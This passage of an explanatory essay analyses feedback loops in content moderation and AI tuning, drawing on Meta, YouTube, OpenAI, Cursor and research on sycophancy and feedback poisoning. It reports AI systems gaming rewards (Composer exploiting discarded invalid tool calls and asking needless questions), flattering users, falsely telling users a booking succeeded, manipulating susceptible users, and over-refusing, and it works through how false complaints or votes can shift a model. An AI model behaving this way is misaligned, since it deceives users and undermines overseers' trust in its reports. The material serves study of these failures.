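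| Q2 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figures rise, fall and rise again over six quarters, roughly as the formula predicts for a quarterly controller with one quarter's delay. But if Meta's explanations are right, nearly every change had a different cause. Part of the 2025 rise was a side effect of the looser settings, and part came from reviewers applying the label more readily to similar posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in measured prevalence in this category to better training. Meta doesn't say how much of the 2025 rise came from the change in labelling, so nobody outside the company can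 tell how much more graphic content people actually saw.

One stretch of this history does look like feedback. Meta loosened its settings in January 2025, found that graphic content had increased, and had taken measures against it by August. Prevalence fell in the last quarter. This is a correction delayed by several months, but a single correction in the right direction isn't an oscillation. Meta has also published no target for prevalence, so it's hard to say whether the fall went too far.

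In the same quarter, just as Meta was adjusting its detection of graphic content, false positives across its systems briefly more than doubled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to a bug, but it could easily be mistaken for overshoot from tightening too hard. Meta also announced in the report that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, so some of the movement in 2026 might come from the new method. Meta attributes that year's rise in graphic content entirely to world events, and a fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

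All these explanations are Meta's accounts of its own performance, and outside measurements are less favourable. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. A news agency report that eNCA carried the next day, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), describes a steep rise in violent threats against politicians and probably draws on the same research. These findings could both be consistent with Meta's, because such comments can multiply and still be a tiny share of all views. Prevalence also counts only what the current rules forbid. Meta relaxed some of its speech rules in 2025, so posts that the new rules allow drop out of the measure even if people see more of them.

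Precision is similarly incomplete because it covers removed posts but not closed accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has been deleting accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only to AI.

### YouTube in 2020

When the pandemic began, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check. Removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, while appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.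 In September, Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported that human reviewers were returning.

YouTube warned creators in March that removals might surge, and it assigned extra staff to appeals before they arrived. Preparing for a predicted error in this way is called feedforward control. The excess removals, wave of appeals and later correction look like feedback, but the appeals were an error signal only if YouTube's decisions depended on them. The decision to remove more videos couldn't have, because YouTube made it before the appeals arrived.

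An outside cause is also enough to explain the reviewers' return. They had left because of the pandemic, and in August YouTube said it was redeploying them as they became able to work. In September Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, explained that software was less precise than people. The appeals would have confirmed this, but YouTube had already known it in March. The reviewers would probably have come back even if nobody had appealed.

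The number of appeals would also have been a poor signal. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals doubled mainly because removals did. The success rate was more informative, but the number of wrong removals can't be calculated from it. The 161,000 reinstated videos are only 1.4% of those removed. If unappealed removals had been wrong as often as appealed ones, about 5.7 million removals would have been mistakes. The true figure is probably well below that, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the range is too wide to use for setting a threshold.

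Even the size of the jump depends on the baseline. Some reports, including Tubefilter's, give 6.1 million removals for the first quarter instead of 5.6 million, but YouTube said removals more than doubled, which fits only the lower figure. The marketing research company WARC described 6.1 million as about two million below normal. The second-quarter figure is about 40% higher than a normal quarter of roughly 8.1 million.

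When YouTube lost its reviewers, it also lost part of its sensor, because it normally uses their verdicts to train its software and check the software's accuracy. For several months it therefore had less feedback for judging how far to tighten. The episode was an outside shock followed by a deliberate policy, and nothing in it suggests that YouTube later overshot in the permissive direction.

### ChatGPT's tone and caution

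ChatGPT's history comes closest to meeting the test. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT too flattering. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, many users complained that it was cold. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes the complaints on Reddit and a promise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make the model warmer. OpenAI soon released a revision that used phrases such as "good question" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* was already reporting a backlash from some users against this version too.

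The revisions continued. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a model that was "warmer by default", and said users had made it clear that they wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists several more changes to the default model:

- On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- On February 10, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone".
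- On March 3, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and dead ends, and said the update directly reflected user feedback.
- On March 16, it reduced teaser-style endings that hint at more to come.

OpenAI was therefore correcting the tone repeatedly in response to users, with delays of days or months and sometimes in opposite directions. That makes loop oscillation plausible but doesn't show that it happened. OpenAI has published neither a measure of warmth nor a target for it, so outsiders can't tell whether a revision overshot. It also kept changing the underlying model, and the same tone instruction can affect a new model differently. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes that it meant February's change to undo January's, and a model can be both more conversational and more measured.

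Disagreement between users could also produce this history. Suppose a tenth of users complain whenever the tone is warm and a different tenth complain whenever it is cool. Every revision then looks like an overcorrection to some users, however quickly OpenAI responds. A lower gain wouldn't help because no single tone suits both groups. Letting users choose a tone would help, and GPT-5.1 came with more presets, including Professional, Candid and Quirky.

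The restrictions related to mental health have a clearer outside cause. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities*, a November 2025 news article, says OpenAI changed GPT-5's default style after several lawsuits over suicides. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. On October 14, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without such problems, and that the company could now relax the restrictions in most cases. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI extended its written guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

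OpenAI was replacing a broad restriction with narrower ones, although with a single threshold this sequence would look like tightening, loosening and tightening again within a month. Better detection of distress let OpenAI be more careful in some conversations and less careful in the rest at the same time. The same division continued afterwards. In December, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, while the March update for everyone cut "overly cautious refusals", in the words of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI again revised its guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant. An outsider who plotted all these changes as one line would see swings that no single setting had produced.

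The release notes also include a swing with a known cause. Users can choose how long some models think before answering. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the two lower settings because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened the Extended setting too. It restored Extended 25 days later. Without this explanation, OpenAI would seem to have cut thinking time too far in response to user preferences and then changed its mind.

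### Why settings may tighten quickly and relax slowly

Meta tightened its removal thresholds soon after the attack in October 2023 and still hadn't restored them in December. An integral controller with one gain would adjust the thresholds at the same speed in both directions for errors of the same size, so a difference in speed suggests either a rule that treats the two directions differently or separate decisions by people.

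This is partly because a murder video that stays online causes immediate and visible harm, while wrongful removals are scattered among people who may never complain. If one harmful post matters as much as ten wrongful removals, an operator should tighten its settings on weaker evidence than it needs to loosen them. This doesn't justify keeping a strict setting indefinitely, since the wrongful removals continue every day.

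Review capacity also matters. Meta at first removed all videos of hostages being kidnapped, even when people shared them to condemn the attack. Around October 20 it began to allow these videos with a warning screen, but only from accounts that were guaranteed extra human review, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers for everyone. It extended the exception to all users on November 16. Software could remove every matching video automatically, but allowing some meant judging why each person had posted. The Oversight Board accepted the original ban but found that Meta should have relaxed it sooner.

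Because of selective labels, an operator with a strict setting may not notice that a danger has passed. A temporary measure with no expiry date stays in place until somebody takes responsibility for ending it.

Relaxing a threshold slowly after each shock can turn separate shocks into a lasting change. Suppose an operator cuts a threshold from 80% to 40% in one day and then raises it by half a percentage point a day. Full recovery takes 80 days, so if a similar crisis comes every two months, each cut starts from a stricter setting than the last and the threshold never returns to 80%.

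Both companies limited the damage by withholding strikes, the marks against an account that can lead to its suspension. YouTube didn't issue them for most videos removed without human review, and Meta didn't issue them when its software removed copies of banned footage. While the shared settings were strict, this kept the deliberate increase in mistakes off individual users' records.

Companies don't always relax restrictions slowly. Meta loosened many systems at once in January 2025, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's warmer GPT-5 would reach all users within a day. A change in tone is easy to reverse, and Meta had deliberately decided to allow more speech. Slow relaxation seems most likely when a company tightened restrictions out of fear of serious harm and nobody has clear evidence that the danger has passed.

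### Logs that would decide between the explanations

Public reports mostly give the measured result and the company's account of it. An investigator would also need the date and size of every change to a setting, the reason for it, and the figures that the decision-makers had at the time to separate the possible causes. Figures revised later would mislead the investigator, because nobody could have acted on them when the decision was made. According to YouTube's public log of changes to its statistics (YouTube, 2025), the company first counted 31,183 reinstated videos for July to September 2023, then found bugs and revised the figure to 26,483 the following May. A controller running on the original figure would have reacted to nearly 18% more reinstatements than had occurred.

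| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Loop oscillation | The setting follows the measured error at a steady delay, under the same rule, and the swings stop when the setting is fixed |
| Outside shock | The error also swings for users whose setting is fixed |
| Policy change | The setting moves after a decision that the error doesn't explain |
| Measurement change | Reviewers using the new method get a different rate from the same old sample |

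The most direct test is to fix the setting for some users. In the example with the seven-day delay, the operator could hold θ constant for a random 5% of users. Their rate of wrongful refusals would stay near 6% after the change in traffic, while everyone else's would swing between 3.6% and 6.8%. If exam season were causing the swings, both groups would show them.

Auditors would have to sample more requests from the fixed group, though. If they draw 200 requests a day from all users, only about 70 a week will come from that group, and the sampling error will be nearly three percentage points, almost as large as the swing. Drawing 100 a day from the fixed group would reduce the weekly error to about 0.9 points. On a social network, the groups would also influence each other, because people reply to posts made under the other group's setting.

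A change in measurement is easier to check for. Before Meta switched its reviewers to their new training in 2025, it could have had some of them label a sample of posts under the old instructions and others label the same sample after training. The difference between the two sets of labels would estimate how much of the apparent rise in graphic content was due to labelling.

Meta also has an automated controller that would be much easier to investigate than its managers' decisions. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company prioritises posts for human review. Many risk models score the posts, but their scores aren't directly comparable, and the models' reliability changes as people break the rules in new ways. The system uses reviewers' verdicts to recalibrate the scores and combines them into one ranking, giving more reliable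 models more influence. It does this with a contextual bandit, a method that learns only from the options it chooses, so it has to try some uncertain ones. Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness rose by 13%.

Here the rule is a program, so engineers can check whether it changed. The delay is the time a post waits for a verdict, and the natural target is that posts given a 60% risk should break the rules 60% of the time. If the observed rate for those posts went from 40% to 75% and back to 45% under the same code, with no matching change in what people posted, that would be good evidence of loop oscillation. The 13% improvement doesn't rule this out, because a system can perform better on average and still oscillate. Replaying the logs with smaller updates would only partly help, because a different ranking would have sent different posts to the reviewers.

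## Drift towards what the signal rewards

A feedback loop can settle smoothly on the wrong behaviour. Suppose the assistant's operator replaces the auditors with a count of complaints, and retrains the model every week to refuse in ways that draw fewer complaints. Over two months, complaints fall steadily from 5% of requests to 1%. The assistant withholds as much as before, but it now gives vague, friendly answers that leave out the risky part, and many users don't realise that it has refused them anything.

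Drift is a lasting movement towards whatever improves the measured signal, in a way that undermines the purpose the signal was meant to serve. An unstable loop is recognisable because it swings around its target, but drift can look like progress on the operator's chart. Lowering the gain reduces oscillation but only slows drift, and faster feedback can produce the wrong result sooner.

The danger is greatest when the controller retrains the model to maximise a reward. The threshold rule stops changing θ once the measured rate reaches 5%. Reward maximisation has no such stopping point, so training keeps changing the model to increase the reward until a penalty or a limit prevents it.

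### How a small tilt grows

Many companies train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which way this moves a given behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the model starts by agreeing in a share p of its answers, light training changes that share by roughly:

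β · p(1 − p) · (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it corrects the user)

Here β is how strongly training favours high rewards, and it corresponds to the gain in a feedback controller. If p, the share of answers that agree, is 20%, β is 0.5 and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average, agreement rises by about four percentage points, to 24%. If agreeing answers score lower on average, agreement falls.

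The analysis covers one idealised round of training, but live retraining repeats the step. If every round starts from the previous round's model and the gap stays the same, agreement rises to about 40% after four rounds, 75% after ten and 97% after twenty, without overshooting or swinging back. Halving β doubles the number of rounds needed to reach each level but doesn't prevent the rise.

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more replies increased agreement on those questions and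 reduced it on the others, so human feedback doesn't push towards flattery everywhere.

### Composer's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses live user sessions to retrain Composer, the model that writes and edits code in its editor. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to increase those rewards. It releases the new version if a set of tests shows no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, and users typically react within an hour of seeing an edit.

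Composer's loop is fast so that it can avoid training on sessions from an older version of the model, and it mostly does. Training on older sessions would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A threshold controller has a similar problem when it relies on week-old audits.

In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, Cursor reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

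| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are modest gains in things users plausibly care about. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of users, so it's hard to judge how meaningful the gains are.

The same loop also produced two failures. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. A discarded example could never earn a negative reward, so Composer in effect learned to exploit selective labels by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

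In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. This failure was subtler because asking is often desirable, such as when a request is ambiguous. But Composer's incentive to ask never reversed, and editing fell sharply.

### Why asking beats editing

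Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward formula, but it has published a simplified one for Tab, its autocomplete feature. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the example of a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

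0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. This is intended for autocomplete, since a bad suggestion interrupts someone who is typing.

The same numbers can be applied to a coding agent that asks a clarifying question, rather than staying silent, when it doesn't make an edit. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, users would accept its edits 80% of the time on the 60 easy ones and 20% of the time on the 40 hard ones. An edit on a hard request has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question earns 0.

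| Policy | Edits | Accepted edits | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit every time | 100 | 56 | 56% | 31 |
| Ask on hard requests | 60 | 48 | 80% | 33 |

Asking raises both the reward and the acceptance rate, but eight fewer people get an edit they would have accepted, and 40 have to answer a question. An operator who watched only the last two columns would see only an improvement. Training will move towards asking even for a gain as small as 0.05 per request.

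If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking on the hard requests brings the total down to 29, and editing every time becomes better. The agent should then ask only when p is below 15%, unless the user's reply would improve the edit enough to offset the penalty.

This calculation explains why editing would fall, but not why it would keep falling, since the agent should still edit when p is above 25%. One possible reason is that answers to questions improve later edits. If an edit has a 60% chance of acceptance now and a 65% chance after one more question, its expected reward is 0.35 now and 0.40 later. Without a penalty for delay, the agent gets a higher expected reward by asking first, even though the edit was already good, and the same may be true of the next question. Cursor mentions only "a particular quirk" in its reward function, so the real cause may have been different.

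The reward encouraged Composer to edit code less often. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline because they were monitoring the editing rate, and they changed the reward function to stabilise it. They don't describe the change.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar routine for the next model's main training, which used simulated coding sessions. Engineers watched for unexpected behaviour and occasionally added rewards to counter it, such as when the model left long stretches of reasoning in code comments or came to use only the terminal. One of their tests checks that the model doesn't edit code when a user has only asked a question. A model that never edited anything would pass, so a second test is needed to check for too little editing.

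### Acceptance rates at GitHub

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as people type, and its developers originally optimised it for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they later realised that focusing heavily on that rate could favour many short, simple suggestions.

Suppose Copilot can offer either a two-character ending for a line, which developers accept 90% of the time, or a 300-character function, which they accept 40% of the time. The short ending has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of 1.8 characters per suggestion, while the function adds 120. GitHub also began to optimise for other measures, including the number of characters that people accept and then keep. Its later model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

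Counting characters can favour padding. An early version that GitHub trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, and the developers added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding, so it may not have been the character count.

An acceptance rate is also hard to interpret without the number of suggestions behind it. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub published similar figures for three releases of a Copilot feature that predicts a developer's next edit. If all these are relative changes, multiplying them gives the change in accepted suggestions:

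| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The Tab model and Copilot's May release were clear improvements because they mostly removed suggestions that people would have rejected. Copilot's November release had the biggest rise in acceptance rate of its three releases, but developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. The change may still have been worthwhile, because developers also hid suggestions about a quarter less often, and some had complained of too many. But if an operator kept training for acceptance alone, the rate could keep rising while the tool became less useful.

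### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flattering chatbot is harder to detect than an idle coding agent. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest explanation of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier, shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

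Several good changes could add up to a bad one by reversing the sign of a reward gap, here the score of a flattering answer minus that of a frank one. Suppose the gap is −0.2 on the primary signal and +0.5 on thumbs ratings. If ratings get 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.06, so training still discourages flattery. Suppose another change halves the primary signal's penalty to 0.1. Without the ratings, training would still discourage flattery after this change too. With both changes, the gap is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.02, and training starts to encourage flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

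Several of OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured it. The A/B tests also looked good because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four employees, that users preferred this version's answers to those of other candidate versions and were more likely to return to it daily.

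Those A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a model trained partly on ratings should do well in tests that count them. The tests could confirm that training had worked, but they were a poor check on whether ratings were a good training signal.

The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

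By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, including user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test results are good.

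### When users expose a fault and when they reward it

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users trying to get work done are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor has since reported that large numbers of synthetic tasks can also cause unexpected reward hacking, as happened with Composer 2.5, and a synthetic task has no user to complain. Code also suits live feedback because a bad edit often fails within minutes, and a user who deletes it leaves evidence without having to rate anything.

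But Cursor's argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which is in doubt. Composer's own failures don't support the argument well. Users may well have been annoyed by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Their annoyance at needless questions, if they felt any, wasn't enough to stop the reward from favouring more of them. Engineers found that problem by monitoring a different metric.

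The best live experiment outside coding comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a heart emoji from the user. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
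|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot say goodbye more often. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished talking.

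The reward could not register users' annoyance at an early goodbye, because an annoyed user leaves no heart, and about 99.9% of messages get no heart anyway. Since only about one message in 1,000 got a heart before the change, the 28% increase amounts to 0.28 extra hearts per 1,000 messages, compared with about 21 extra messages containing "bye". The reward model was already very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. A better predictor of hearts would not have helped, because the problem was using hearts as the target.

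*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated. A language model flagged those in which Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or dictating a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they appeared to regret.

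That difference makes sense, because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the assistant was right. Ratings are therefore least informative about faults that users can't see. The data are limited, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer.

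Training on user feedback can teach a model a fault that only some users reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and gave a good rating. In simulated therapy sessions where only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot still learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed nothing unusual.

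That chatbot could tell the two kinds of user apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studied a model that could not, training it for user satisfaction on a mixed population whose preferences were hidden. The model could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but it became more likely to endorse both, including users who explicitly asked it not to simply validate them. When feedback goes into a shared record, users who reward flattery can therefore change the answers everyone gets, even without malicious intent.

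The size of the problem is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. Much of this came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website and −2.3 points in one designed to represent diverse values.

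This is good evidence against the idea that people simply like flattery. It is less reassuring about live retraining, because a small bias can build up over many rounds. However, a bias in the raw signal does not always persist through the rest of training. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that using it to select answers did not much change the rate of disempowering ones.

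Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove the tilt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play those qualities down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

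Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty only from the reward of agreeing answers. If every agreeing answer scored 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.5. However, the correction requires a detector that recognises agreement, even when a reply only hints at it, and training can also exploit the detector's mistakes.

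## Users who deliberately shape a shared record

Users who reward flattery can bias a shared record without meaning to, but some people bias it on purpose. A person who submits false reports can change the answers other users get, because the controller adjusts the model as it would to correct a real error.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what they can submit, how much weight each submission carries, and whether they want the assistant to allow more or refuse more. They can usually send requests, complain about refusals and report answers as harmful, but can't edit the record directly.

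### False complaints

Suppose the assistant's operator stops paying auditors and counts every complaint about a refusal as a wrongful refusal. The update rule stays the same, with γ at 0.005 and a target of 5%. One false complaint raises θ by 0.00475, and 19 undisputed decisions lower it by the same amount. If the operator accepts 43 false complaints in quick succession, θ rises by about 0.2, for example from 0.70 to 0.90. The assistant then answers requests from any user that it would have refused a few minutes earlier.

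Undoing that jump takes at least 817 decisions. An assistant with a million requests a day makes that many in about 70 seconds, but a company's internal tool with 60 requests a day takes two weeks. A burst of complaints is therefore far more useful to someone trying to manipulate a small service than a large one.

To keep θ high on a busy service, the attacker has to keep complaining. If false complaints amount to 3% of decisions, the controller settles where genuine wrongful refusals are 2%, because it holds the reported total at 5%. With a million requests a day, that takes 30,000 false complaints a day. Lowering γ to 0.0005 would mean that 43 complaints raise θ by only 0.02, but it wouldn't change the long-run drop in genuine wrongful refusals.

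If false complaints exceed 5% of decisions, the controller keeps raising θ even when there are no wrongful refusals. The operator can limit the rise by checking the log and counting only complaints about refused requests. Once θ passes the highest score the attacker can produce, none of their requests are refused, so they can't make any more complaints that count. This doesn't help much if the attacker only wanted an answer to that highest-scoring request.

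*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves a general version of this result for forecasting. Reports of errors that didn't happen and failures to report real errors push the threshold in opposite directions. The long-run average can miss its target by the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of decisions. The bound also includes an allowance for false reports that push the threshold beyond its useful range.

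Random reporting mistakes don't cancel out, because real errors are rare. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and a random 5% of reports are wrong. In 100 decisions with 10 errors, an average of 4.5 correct decisions will be reported as errors, and only 0.5 errors will be reported as correct. The controller overcorrects, and the true error rate settles at about 5.6%. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in an image-classification test, where the sets of possible labels became larger and more cautious as more reports were corrupted. In the assistant's case, overcorrection would make it too permissive instead.

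Their simpler remedy is to ignore reports that can't be true, much like the check against the log. The stronger one is to occasionally set the threshold to an extreme where the correct report is already known, measure how often the reports are false, and use that rate to correct the others. This kept coverage close to its target in the image test. But the assistant would have to spend some time either answering every request, including dangerous ones, or refusing every request. An attacker who recognised these trials could also report honestly during them and lie the rest of the time.

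### False reports of harm

Some attackers want a service to refuse more. Campaigners who object to a topic might report every answer about it as dangerous, and a competitor might want to make the assistant useless.

The controller for harmful answers has a target of 1%. One false report of harm lowers θ by 0.00495, and each decision without a report raises it by only 0.00005, so undoing one report takes 99 such decisions. Lowering θ by 0.2 takes 41 reports, and recovery takes 4,059 decisions, about five times as many as after the false complaints. A stricter target therefore makes the effect of each false report last longer. If false reports exceed 1% of decisions, θ falls until the assistant refuses even the attackers' own requests, which they can make as innocent as they like. By then, it refuses nearly everyone who asks about medicines or computer security.

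These reports are also harder to check than complaints about refusals, because they may describe later events in someone's home or bank account. They work especially well against an operator who requires less evidence to tighten settings than to loosen them.

An attacker can make the assistant stricter without lying, because every request it answers lowers θ slightly. If bots double the traffic by asking for recipes, the controller lets wrongful refusals rise to 5% of the doubled total, which is 10% of real users' requests. Every entry in the record is accurate, as in the earlier example of harmless requests worded to look dangerous, so checking whether reports are true won't stop the attack.

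### Attacks on live services

The clearest documented cases involve spam filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes spammers reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them let more spam through, so they are good evidence that people attack shared records, but not that the attacks succeed.

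The same account describes attacks in the other direction, meant to harm a target. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor.

The best-known chatbot case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because of its offensive posts. In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't specify. Tay may have learned the abuse from users or repeated it on request, and this was an attack on a shared record only if Tay learned it.

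In a 2008 laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails.

Some published examples are illustrations rather than incidents or experiments. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible scenario in which a travel assistant learns to prefer a fraudulent flight company because a network of bots gives the company five stars.

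### Votes that changed a model's answers

A false vote on a language model's answer can change the model's weights, whereas a false complaint about the assistant changes one number. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could use votes to teach a model a false claim or an unwanted behaviour. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, but couldn't write the replies or access the training system. The attacker therefore had to get the model to produce the unwanted content some of the time, and then reward it.

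The researchers, mostly at MIT, usually mixed 200 of the attacker's votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the result. They then tested it without the attacker's prompts, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions:

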